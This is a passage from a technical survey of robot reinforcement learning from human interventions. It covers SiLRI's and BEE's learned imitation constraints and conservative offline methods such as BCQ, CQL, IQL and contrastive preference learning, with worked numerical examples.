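If the critic had rated a movement of 0.5 centimetres highest, the limit would have had no effect and λ would have settled at zero. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which plans the movements of self-driving cars, therefore uses the multiplier as a measure of safety. Zero means that the limit has no effect, a positive finite value means that the car is at the limit, and an infinite value means that no action can satisfy it. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) caps the multiplier so that it cannot grow forever in states where no action can satisfy the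 limit. In principle, a policy can always satisfy SiLRI's limit by copying the human's average action.

A single multiplier for the whole task can only control an average. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it penalises every state equally, which tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A robot passes through too many states to give each its own stored multiplier, so a network has to output the multiplier λ(s) for each state s.

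The multiplier always lags a little behind the policy, so it overshoots, and the multiplier network spreads the overshoot to similar states that needed no penalty. Later training can also erase a penalty that a dangerous state still needs. Zhang and colleagues counter this with an extra penalty that acts immediately and grows with the square of the violation, and they train the network towards a calculated target for each multiplier. SiLRI uses a simpler safeguard, training its multiplier network at a hundredth of the speed of its other networks.

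### SiLRI's three formulas

SiLRI first trains a model of the human on the demonstrations and interventions. For each state, this model outputs an average action μ_h(s) and a spread σ_h(s), the standard deviation of the human's actions. With π(s) as the policy's average action, the constraint is

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \mu_h(s) \rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_h(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

where κ is a constant. Zhao and colleagues derive this from a limit on the KL divergence between the policy and the human model. If both follow bell curves, the part of the divergence that depends on their distance is the squared distance divided by 2σ_h². The same deviation therefore costs more where the human's spread is small. Their proof claims that the KL limit implies the distance limit, but its inequalities only support the reverse. That is the more useful direction anyway, because a policy that obeys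 the simple rule then also obeys the original one.

The policy minimises

$$L_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\mu_h(s)\rVert^2}{1+\lambda(s)}\right]$$

If λ(s) is 3, the denominator is 4, so the critic's value has a weight of 1/4 and imitation has a weight of 3/4. If λ(s) is 0, the critic's value has all the weight. In the cabinet-opening task, the average λ(s) quickly rose above 1 while the policy's actions still differed greatly from the human's. It later settled at about 0.3, which gave imitation a weight of about 23%.

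The weights don't show how strongly each part moves the policy, because a Q-value and a squared distance have different units. The multiplier can compensate for this. If the critic's term in the sideways example were ten times larger, dual ascent would raise λ from 2 to 20 and the policy would still stop at 1 centimetre. OHP-RL's gate has no such correction, so its behaviour changes with the size of the reward.

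The multiplier network minimises

$$L_{\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[-\lambda(s)\,\big(\lVert \pi(s)-\mu_h(s)\rVert^2 - \kappa\,\sigma_h(s) - c\big)\Big]$$

so λ(s) grows when the expression in the inner brackets is positive. Zhao and colleagues set κ to 6, the number of action dimensions, and add a constant c of 0.1 to loosen the limit. They average σ_h over the dimensions.

This loss compares the *squared* distance with κσ_h, whereas the stated constraint uses the distance itself. This difference changes how the limit behaves, though the paper doesn't discuss it. In the table, each action dimension runs from −1 to 1 and κ is 6 in both columns.

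| Human spread | Allowed distance, stated constraint | Allowed distance, training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.76 |

SiLRI tightens where people act consistently, but far less sharply than its constraint suggests. When the variation in the human's actions falls tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, the distance that SiLRI allows in training only halves. Even with a perfectly consistent human, the policy may deviate by 0.32.

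### Eight tasks on two robot arms

Zhao and colleagues trained SiLRI, HIL-SERL, ConRFT and HG-DAgger for 40 to 65 minutes on each of eight real tasks, including folding a rag and inserting a USB plug. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the task without help. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, saving about 18 minutes. On the cabinet task, SiLRI took about 15 minutes, and the other two reinforcement learning methods, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, took 10 to 20 minutes longer.

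This comparison can't apply to all eight tasks, because HIL-SERL never hung the knot unaided and SiLRI was at only about 74% after nearly an hour of pushing a T-shaped block.

The knot task best shows what each part of SiLRI contributes. SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated in its data. Each figure is an average over the last ten runs, so 100% means at least ten successes in a row. But HG-DAgger did better than every other method in the first ten minutes of training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the large workspace, in which objects could move by up to 30 centimetres, compared with less than 10 in earlier studies. Reinforcement learning takes a long time to explore so much space, and imitation shortens the search.

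They then removed parts of SiLRI on the task of closing a trash bin:

- Without the critic's term, the policy had some success after about 10 minutes but ended up much worse.
- Without imitation, it did about as well as the full method in the end, but about 13 minutes later.
- With a constant multiplier of 0.5, it learned as fast as the full method and worked unaided after 10 minutes, but its performance dropped when more poor interventions came in.

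The last result supports changing the weight of imitation, but it doesn't show that the weight has to depend on the state. SiLRI's multiplier also falls during training, and a single weight that shrank over time might have prevented the drop too. The team didn't test a version with the same limit in every state, so the experiment leaves open whether tightening the limit where people act consistently helped on this task.

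Two operators of different skill also trained policies to push the T-shaped block. The skilled one needed 99 steps on average for a successful run and the unskilled one 125. Averaged over the two operators, SiLRI stayed at about 74% in the last ten minutes, while HG-DAgger reached an average of 63%, with a lower confidence bound as low as 40%. The evidence is weak because there was only one training run per operator and method. SiLRI was also compared only with pure imitation, and any method that also learns from the task reward might have done better with the unskilled operator.

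### A separate limit for each direction

SiLRI averages the spread of the operator's actions over all directions of movement, so its limit can be too loose in directions where the operator is precise and too tight in the others. BEE, published in September 2026 by Weihui Zhao and colleagues, sets a separate limit for each direction.

BEE starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network pretrained on many robot recordings that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. BEE fine-tunes this model on demonstrations of the task and then freezes it. At each decision, the model proposes a short sequence of actions, ã, and a small policy adds an adjustment. Another network, the *correction model*, learns from interventions how a person would change the proposal. It predicts an average correction and a spread σ_i for each of the D numbers in the sequence. Adding the average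 correction to ã gives the predicted human action â.

The distance between the policy's action a and this prediction is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_i - \hat a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \le 0.3$$

This is a squared *Mahalanobis distance*, averaged over the dimensions. It measures each deviation in units of the human's spread in that direction. Suppose the policy deviates by 0.2 in each of two dimensions, and the human's spreads are 0.1 and 0.5. The terms are (0.2/0.1)² = 4 and (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16, and their mean is 2.08, well over the limit. Removing the second deviation would only reduce the mean to 2, while reducing the first to 0.06 would bring it down to 0.26. The policy therefore has to follow the human where the human is consistent. An ordinary squared distance would count the two deviations equally, at 0.04 each.

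Like SiLRI, BEE uses a network to learn a multiplier λ(s) for each state and divides the policy's loss by 1 + λ(s). Its loss also contains a fixed penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's proposal. Where human corrections vary, the policy can therefore depart from them but is still penalised for departing from the proposal.

Weihui Zhao and colleagues tested whether people are more consistent in some directions than in others. They used recorded interventions, held out from training, from the task of plugging in a phone charger. The spread of the human actions varied by a factor of about three across the arm's seven joints. The model's predicted spreads followed the same pattern, and its predicted actions were closer to the human's than the original proposals were in every joint.

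### What BEE gained, and from what

The main comparison covers three tasks on a real two-armed robot and one in simulation. RLT, the closest competitor, also refines a frozen model's proposals, but when a human takes over, it stores the human's action in place of the proposal. DSRL steers the pretrained model by choosing the random noise the model starts from, and cannot use human corrections. Each method had 90 practice runs per real task and 45 in simulation. For BEE and RLT, these included about 20 runs of corrections collected in advance.

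| Method | Charge phone | Hang snack bag | Align cloth | Place bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

The average gap of almost 34 percentage points is partly due to RLT learning more slowly. RLT reached 96.7% on the phone task with about three times as much online practice data, according to a footnote. Using that figure instead of 58.3% would raise RLT's average to 67.1%, still far below BEE's. RLT has no public code, so Weihui Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild it, and their version of this competing method may be less well tuned than the original.

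For the phone and cloth tasks, the figures cover only the final, delicate phase. Each figure comes from 60 test runs, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Humans controlled 30.5% of the training steps on average with BEE and 49.0% with RLT.

SiLRI was a baseline on two of the tasks, hanging the snack bag and placing the bowl. It failed every test, although the operator was in control for over 90% of its training. This is weak evidence about how the two kinds of constraint compare, because BEE started with a model that could already do much of the task. SiLRI and HIL-SERL, which also failed every test, had a pretrained image encoder but had to learn the movements from scratch, on tasks that last up to a minute.

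A fairer test changed only one part of BEE, replacing its separate limits with a single limit per state. This version did as well as BEE on the phone task but much worse on the snack bag task. That difference is the best evidence in either paper that the details of human consistency matter, though it comes from one task.

Training the policy on the raw corrections, without a correction model, also did poorly on the snack bag. A correction model without the proposal as an input did even worse. Suppose the pretrained model sometimes proposes a point 1 centimetre too far left and sometimes 2 centimetres too far right, and the operator always moves the gripper to the correct place. The corrections vary by 3 centimetres even though the operator is perfectly consistent. If the correction model doesn't receive the proposal, it counts the pretrained model's variation as the operator's.

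### Consistent people can be consistently wrong

The spread of a person's actions shows how repeatable they are, but not whether a better action exists. An operator who always approaches the shelf too slowly or grips the mug in an awkward place produces a tight cluster of poor actions. In Yinuo Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the same operator supervised every method on a given task, so a personal habit could easily look like reliable knowledge.

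A Lagrange multiplier makes this kind of mistake hard to correct. In the sideways example, suppose the critic is right about moving 3 centimetres. With a fixed penalty weight of 2, making the critic's preference ten times stronger would move the policy to 2.5 centimetres. With a learned multiplier, the weight rises in response and keeps the policy at 1 centimetre, however strong the evidence from the task. In practice, SiLRI's slow learning rate and its constant c weaken this effect. But neither SiLRI nor BEE has a mechanism to relax the limit when the human's action earns less reward than the policy's.

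One experiment comes close to testing this. When Mo and colleagues had the operator retreat to a safe region at every takeover, SiLRI's success rate on the sandbag more than halved. The repeated retreats may well have produced a small spread and a tight limit around an unhelpful action, but Mo and colleagues did not report the spread.

A large spread can also be misleading. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that a reward for completion often allows several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Suppose an operator does each half the time, with sideways actions of −0.5 and 0.5. A bell curve fitted to these actions has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5. The average action heads straight for the middle of the object, which the operator never did, and the spread could be mistaken for doubt although every grasp was deliberate. Because the limit is loose, the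 policy can still choose a side, but the critic has to find the right one with little help from the human data. BEE at least loosens the limit only in the sideways direction, whereas SiLRI's averaging across directions loosens it in the others too.

SiLRI relies mainly on the critic for the precise work on which people vary most, so the critic must have learned accurate values for movements that leave little room for error. The knot result suggests that this can work after an hour of practice. But early in training, the critic may overrate an action that the robot has never tried, and the loose limit will do little to stop the policy from taking it.

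### A spread for states without corrections

SiLRI's human model is trained to assign high probability to recorded human actions, using only states in which a person acted. But half of each training batch for the policy and the multiplier comes from the online buffer, which includes steps the robot took alone. The human model still outputs an average and a spread for those states, and SiLRI uses them as if they described a person's actions.

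Suppose the mug is lying on its side, which never occurs in the human data, and the right action is 1.2 away from the network's guess. If the network outputs a spread of 0.3, the training loss allows a distance of 1.38, and the policy can learn the right action. If it outputs 0.05, the loss allows only 0.63, and the multiplier pushes the policy back towards the guess. Nothing in training makes the larger spread more likely. Far from its data, the network can output a small spread around a wrong guess, and the policy is then pulled strongly towards an action that no human recommended.

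OHP-RL at least lowers its gate at states from the online buffer and applies human guidance only at states where someone took over. SiLRI has neither protection. Yinuo Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human data are missing for states that only the policy visits, and give this as a reason for fitting the bell curve. But the numbers the fit produces for those states aren't evidence of what a person would do there.

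Zhao and colleagues' instructions to operators make some of these gaps larger. Operators complete the first three to five runs themselves. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they should let it explore until time runs out. They step in only when it has gone wrong twice in the same place, and then at the point where the deviation begins. After five failures in a row, they demonstrate the whole task again. Operators wait because Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake slowed learning. But this means that states far off course rarely get a correction, so the human model has to extrapolate most in those states.

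SiLRI and BEE both include measures to keep the spread from shrinking too far. SiLRI updates its human model only after 50 new human steps, and BEE after 100 new corrections. In its phone experiment, BEE also sets a minimum of 0.02 for each variance, which is a spread of about 0.14. These measures prevent false certainty from training too long on a few examples, but they don't widen the spread in unfamiliar states. BEE's penalty for leaving the pretrained model's proposal offers some protection there if the proposal is sensible.

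Weihui Zhao and colleagues state that the predicted uncertainty is less reliable where corrections are sparse, and they checked its accuracy only on intervention data. SiLRI's recovery from a moved trash bin suggests that the predictions can be good enough near familiar states. A direct test would be to have people act in states the robot had reached alone and compare their actions with the predicted average and spread, but neither team reports one. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), several of whom had developed SiLRI, model how much the final reward varies instead of estimating the human's uncertainty.

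## Cautious value estimates for actions missing from the data

SiLRI and BEE give the critic more influence where people's actions vary, so they rely on its estimates for movements that may never have been tried. Researchers have worked on such estimates for years in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on stored records without letting it act. Because the policy can't correct a false value by acting, the training method has to keep the estimates cautious. Methods for learning from human interventions have since adopted several remedies from offline reinforcement learning.

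### How a false value feeds itself

In the mug example, a false value of 0.95 for letting go raised the target for the previous step from 0.72 to 0.855. The error can also grow because one network produces all the estimates. When training raises the value of a recorded action, it also raises the values of similar untried actions, and the policy picks from those actions when the algorithm calculates the next target.

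Suppose the arm hovers in front of the shelf, so that each recorded step leads to almost the same state and earns no reward. Suppose also that the network always estimates the value of some untried movement as 15% higher than that of the recorded one. With γ = 0.9, each round of updates multiplies the recorded action's value by 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. A value of 0.80 becomes 1.13 after 10 rounds and about 4.5 after 50, although no run can earn more than 1. The value grows whenever the overestimate exceeds about 11% at γ = 0.9, or about 1% at γ = 0.99. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) notes that such errors can make learning collapse.

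More varied data don't necessarily prevent this. In one of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, the agent that collected the million steps added large random disturbances to its actions in order to cover many situations. An agent trained on those data still had unstable value estimates and performed poorly.

Missing actions are only one of the causes they identify. If an action's outcome depends on chance, a few records can give a skewed picture of it. Training also puts most weight on actions that are common in the data, so the estimate for a rare action can be poor even if the new policy uses it often.

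### Choosing among familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, *Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), restricts the choice of actions. A generative network learns from the records which actions are likely in each state and proposes several of them. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and BCQ selects the one with the highest value under the critic. In the mug example, BCQ would propose both lowering the mug and sliding it in, and would select lowering it, which has a value of 0.78. The critic would still contain the false value of 0.95, but neither the policy nor the targets would use it.

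Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in problems with a finite number of states and no chance events, a table-based version of BCQ does at least as well as the policy that collected the data when starting from any recorded state. A neural network version has no such guarantee, because the actions it proposes in states unlike the recorded ones are guesses. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a version of BCQ for Atari games. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that collected the data, and BCQ did better than all of those algorithms.

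The number of proposals matters more than it may seem. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.1. The best-looking of 10 candidates will appear about 0.15 better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 0.32 better. A longer search therefore finds larger errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, address this by scoring each candidate with

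$$\text{score}(a) = \bar Q(a) - \lambda\,\text{spread}\big(Q_1(a),\dots,Q_M(a)\big) + w\,z(a)$$

Here Q̄ is the average estimate of M critics, and the second term subtracts a multiple of their disagreement. The last term, z(a), measures how typical of the recorded data the action is, compared with the other candidates. With λ = 1 and w = 0, an action with an average estimate of 0.95 and a spread of 0.40 scores 0.55. It ranks below an action with an average of 0.78 and a spread of 0.05, which scores 0.73. Engineers can change the number of candidates and both weights after training.

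### Lowering the values themselves

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the caution into the critic. Their method, CQL, lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. For a single state with a separate value for each action, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\Big(\sum_a \mu(a)\,Q(a) - \sum_a \beta(a)\,Q(a)\Big) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \beta(a)\big(Q(a) - y(a)\big)^2$$

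Here β(a) is the share of the data in which action a occurs, not a gate. The distribution μ(a) sets how strongly the penalty acts on each action, α is the penalty's overall weight, and y(a) is the ordinary target. The last term pulls each value towards its target, more strongly for common actions.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

$$\alpha\big(\mu(a) - \beta(a)\big) + \beta(a)\big(Q(a) - y(a)\big) = 0$$

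Dividing by β(a) and rearranging gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

An action loses value if the penalty distribution favours it more than the data do, and gains value in the opposite case. Here is the result for three actions with α = 0.1:

| Action | Target y | Data share β | Penalty share μ | μ/β − 1 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.3 | −0.50 | 1.05 |
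| B | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 | −0.43 | 0.64 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.00 | 0.90 |

Action C had the highest target but little data. The update halves its value to 0.90, so action A now has the highest value, at 1.05. Action C falls below A only when α exceeds about 0.084, so at α = 0.05 the policy would still choose C. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same effect for whole policies, which choose recorded actions more often as α grows.

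One common version of CQL sets μ(a) in proportion to e^{Q(a)}, so the penalty falls mainly on actions with high current values. For values of 1.0, 0.6 and 1.8, this gives shares of 0.26, 0.17 and 0.57, close to those in the table. An overrated action receives more of the penalty, which weakens as the action's value drops.

The formula fails for an action that never occurs in the data, because β(a) is then zero. If values were stored in a table, the penalty would keep lowering that action's value because nothing would counteract it. Kumar and colleagues' analysis assumes that every action has some probability in the data. With a neural network, the values of recorded actions also influence those of similar unrecorded ones, so in practice the result depends on how the network generalises. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains that CQL's penalty mostly lowers the values of unrecorded actions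 because the target term keeps those of recorded actions close to their targets.

CQL can overestimate individual actions, as it did with action A, which ended up 0.05 above its target. Kumar and colleagues prove that the average estimated value under the policy stays at or below the true average if μ is the policy's own distribution and α is large enough to outweigh sampling errors. The required α shrinks as the data grow. With the numbers in the table, the average falls from 1.32 to 0.89.

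In experiments, CQL often earned two to five times the final reward of earlier methods. On several datasets collected from people, it was the only method that beat plain behaviour cloning. Dai and colleagues have since applied the same idea to language models, lowering the values of unsupported tokens.

### An imitation term, or no untried actions at all

In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fujimoto and Gu changed only the policy's training. They started from TD3, a standard algorithm that trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in its targets, and added a behaviour-cloning term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the loss of the resulting method, TD3+BC, as

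$$L_\pi = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(s) - a\rVert^2\big]$$

where a is the recorded action. Suppose the recorded action is to stay still, and the critic's value rises by 1 for every centimetre the gripper moves to the left. The policy then minimises −λx + x² and moves λ/2 centimetres. With λ = 1 it moves half a centimetre, however far the critic's false slope continues. The term also protects the critic indirectly, because the policy picks the actions for the targets and now stays near the data.

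The method uses the same weight λ in every state, whereas SiLRI learns a separate weight for each. A steeper false slope in the value estimate also moves the policy further from the data. But the method is simple, and Fujimoto and Gu found that it matched the best offline algorithms of the time.

*Implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never asks the critic about an action outside the data. It learns a second network V(s) for the value of a state and uses it in the target r + γV(s′). If V were simply the average value of the recorded actions, the policy could improve only a little on the data. IQL therefore trains V with a lopsided loss:

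$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The bracket equals τ when the recorded action is better than V and 1 − τ when it is worse. With τ above one half, better actions raise V more strongly than worse ones lower it. The mug example has 40 records of lowering the mug, valued at 0.78, and 25 of sliding it in, valued at 0.53. The table shows the resulting state value and the target for the previous step, with γ = 0.9.

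| τ | State value V | Target for the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (plain average) | 0.684 | 0.615 |
| 0.7 | 0.727 | 0.654 |
| 0.9 | 0.764 | 0.687 |
| close to 1 | 0.780 | 0.702 |

This calculation never uses the false 0.95 for letting go, and no target exceeds the best achievable value of 0.72. With few records, the highest estimate may be high only by chance, so a τ close to 1 can make the targets too high, even though it seems best here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and resisting this noise. Randomness in what follows an action causes less error, because Q still averages over the possible next states.

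IQL gets its policy by cloning the recorded actions, with each weighted by e^{η(Q−V)}, as *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes. A larger constant η makes the policy favour better actions more strongly. People lowered the mug in 62% of the records. The policy would lower it 77% of the time with η = 3 and about 95% of the time with η = 10.

Later methods have improved on all of these. GEM's comparison uses D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs, mostly from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The "medium" data come from a partially trained policy, the "medium-replay" data come from that policy's training history, and the "medium-expert" data combine the medium data with an expert's runs. ReBRAC is a refined version of TD3+BC. EDAC trains many critics and uses the lowest of their estimates.

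| Data | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | ReBRAC | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 48.1 | 47.0 | 48.3 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 44.8 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 90.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 103.8 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 60.3 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 102.3 | 101.7 |

GEM scored 54.4, 49.6 and 101.0 on the half-cheetah data, between the older methods and EDAC. The three older methods use quite different mechanisms but score within a few points of each other on most rows. On these tasks, careful tuning and better estimates of uncertainty made more difference than the choice between penalising values, penalising actions and avoiding untried actions. All the data come from programs, though, and data from people may contain other kinds of gaps.

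### Preferences leave the same gap without a critic

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that a method that learns directly from human comparisons can still have this problem, even though it has no critic that could overrate actions. The paper's method, CPL, trains a policy on pairs of short recorded stretches of behaviour, with a person's preference for one stretch in each pair. It assumes that people judge how close each stretch comes to the best possible behaviour. If two robots both fail to reach a goal, for example, a person will usually prefer the one that moved towards it, although both earned the same reward.

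Under this assumption, the policy's own log-probabilities can serve as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \lambda\,\alpha\sum_{-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right]$$

The plus sign marks the preferred stretch and the minus sign marks the other. α is a scaling constant, and λ is 1 in the basic method. CPL finds the best policy under its assumptions if it has unlimited comparisons, but many policies fit equally well when data is limited.

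Hejna and colleagues prove this with one state and three actions. In the mug example, suppose people compared only two actions, lowering the mug slowly and sliding it in, and preferred each equally often. Any policy that gives those two actions equal probability fits the comparisons perfectly. It could use each half the time, or use each 10% of the time and let go of the mug from above the other 80%. Nobody compared letting go with anything, so the loss doesn't depend on how likely the policy is to do it, as long as the other two probabilities stay equal. The same construction works in larger problems and gives infinitely many policies with the same loss, some of which mostly choose actions missing from the data.

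The conservative regulariser sets λ below 1, so the log-probability of the rejected stretch counts less. The table gives the loss per comparison for α = 1.

| Policy: lower, slide, let go | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.69 | 1.43 |

With λ = 1, halving both recorded probabilities leaves the loss unchanged because the two effects cancel. With λ = 0.5 they no longer cancel, and the loss rises if the policy shifts probability from both recorded actions, in equal proportion, to unseen ones. Lowering the probability of an action that people consistently reject still lowers the loss, so that action can end up less likely than an unseen one. The regulariser acts only in states that appear in the comparisons. If no comparison includes the mug lying on its side, no term in the loss favours any action in that state.

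Hejna and colleagues also tried adding a behaviour-cloning loss, as Cai and colleagues do for driving, and a penalty for deviating from a cloned policy. The lopsided weighting worked best in their experiments.

The direct evidence for the regulariser is weaker than the proof. On a simulated drawer-opening task, CPL generally worked well at every λ that Hejna and colleagues tried, and they concluded that tuning λ further could have improved their results. They measured task success but not how often the trained policies chose unseen actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap the regulariser closes.

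CPL generally did well against a method that fits a reward model to the comparisons and then applies IQL. When a program made the comparisons and each stretch of behaviour appeared in only one, CPL did better on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. Results with a few hundred real human preferences were mixed. CPL scored 109 against 89 on one hopping dataset but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences don't fit their assumption, because one person produced them using a fixed set of rules.

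### Copying the better of two actions

Two papers from August 2026 apply cautious value estimates to human interventions. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, reduce BCQ's list of candidates to two. For each state from the replay buffer, the critic compares the recorded action, which may be a human correction, with the policy's current choice. The policy then imitates the one with the higher value:

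$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_\pi,\, a_b\}} Q(s,a), \qquad L_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(s) - a^*\rVert^2\big]$$

Here a_b is the action from the buffer. Unlike OHP-RL's soft gate, this rule applies either fully or not at all. Wang and Wang argue that partial weights would keep pulling the policy towards old actions after it had learned better ones. They make the same objection to IQL's weighted cloning, which only imitates recorded actions.

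Their critic also avoids the feedback loop described earlier. It learns from the discounted reward that each recorded run went on to earn, so the value of an untried action never enters a target. The drawback is that when a human rescues a run, the mistake before the rescue gets credit for the success.

The critic can still overrate the policy's action when comparing it with the human's. Wang and Wang point out that the rule selects only actions from the policy or the buffer, but the policy's action may itself be far from the data. If the critic wrongly rates that action higher, it becomes the target, and a policy that outputs a single action doesn't change at that step. The policy misses a good correction, but it doesn't move further towards the false peak, as it would under ordinary maximisation. Because the rule selects only from these actions, the policy can improve on the human only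 if its exploration happens to produce better ones and puts them into the buffer.

Wang and Wang tested versions that evaluate either single actions or short sequences of actions, on a simulated peg task and on inserting a USB plug with a real arm. Training on the real arm started from 20 demonstrations. The table gives each method's best success rate and the hours it took to reach it.

| Method | Peg, simulated | Hours | USB, real | Hours |
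|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 3.19 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Max-Q, single actions | 96% | 0.67 | 96% | 1.0 |
| Max-Q, sequences (ACT) | 99% | 0.32 | 99% | 0.5 |
| Max-Q, sequences (flow) | 96% | 0.50 | 96% | 0.8 |
| EXPO | 30% | 1.55 | 30% | 2.4 |
| E2HiL | 90% | 2.36 | 90% | 3.7 |

On the real robot, the best version reached 99% in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about 5 hours to reach 100%, which would save an operator a lot of time. However, all six success rates are the same in simulation and on the real robot, and every real-robot time is about 1.5 to 1.6 times the simulated one. Separate experiments on different tasks would hardly ever agree so closely, and Wang and Wang don't comment on it, so the USB result needs independent confirmation. In simulation, they also timed every method except HIL-SERL from the first saved version of the policy, which leaves out some early running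 time.

Wang and Wang have also not yet shown which part of the method matters. They plan to report comparisons that would separate the effect of the critic from that of the imitation rule. They also acknowledge that noisy early estimates can lead the method to select the wrong action. Averaging several critics reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Exploring by the lower part of the distribution

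GAINS, a method by Zhang and colleagues, deals with the unreliable timing of human interventions. They showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. GAINS penalises the policy when an operator takes over, so this inconsistency means the same action in the same state will sometimes be penalised and sometimes not.

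In GAINS, several critics each output a range of possible total rewards, from poor to good, whereas an ordinary critic would output only the average. The algorithm pools these estimates for the next state and discards the highest ones before calculating its targets, which limits overestimation. When the robot explores, the policy suggests several actions, and the robot carries out the one whose lower estimates have the highest average.

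For example, suppose an action earns −1 in three cases out of ten and 9 in the other seven, while a second action always earns 5.5. The first has the higher average, 6.0, but its lowest seven outcomes average only 4.7, so the robot takes the second. Zhang and colleagues use a cut-off of 70% in one illustration of their method, GAINS. At that setting, it leaves out the best 30% of outcomes and averages the rest, rather than focusing on only the very worst.

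This guards against actions whose results vary, but not against actions missing from the data. The network could predict a narrow range of high rewards for an untried action, and the exploration rule would then favour it. Discarding the highest estimates helps only if some critics give lower ones.

Unlike most of the studies above, Zhang and colleagues measured harm, counting every time the arm left its workspace, moved too fast or hit itself on a simulated box-arranging task. Removing the cautious exploration rule raised the total number of these violations over training by 28 on average and lowered success by 13.4%. The full method reached 94% success, and its final policy had no violations. RLIF, which also learns from the timing of takeovers, had a success rate 44 percentage points lower.

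Trained programs made those corrections, while people decided when to intervene. For the two hardest simulated tasks, including the boxes, Zhang and colleagues had trained the correcting program with GAINS itself, which may have favoured GAINS over its competitors. On the two easier tasks, AWAC, which clones recorded actions in proportion to their estimated advantage, did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other competing methods. GAINS also exceeded 90% success on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, after 35 to 60 minutes.

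### What caution costs

In the CQL example, the update lowered action C from 1.8 to 0.9. It would have done the same if 1.8 had been correct. In that case, if 5% of the records came from an expert who uses action C and the rest from beginners, CQL would teach the policy to choose action A and lose 0.8 in true value. An action's rarity doesn't show whether the network has overestimated its value or few people have the skill to use it.

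*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested such mixtures with two simulated walking robots. As the share of random behaviour in the data grew, CQL's performance fell, although the rest of the data came from an expert. The paper also shows how the underestimate depends on the difference between the policy π and the data. In one step, without network errors, the policy's average value falls by α times

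$$\sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a) - \beta(a)\big)^2}{\beta(a)}$$

For the three actions above, with π equal to μ, the sum is 4.26 and the average falls by 0.43. Action C contributes 4.05 of that sum. The reductions build up over future steps, as rewards do. If the policy differed from the data by this much at every step, the total reduction with γ = 0.9 would approach 4.3, more than three times the original average of 1.32.

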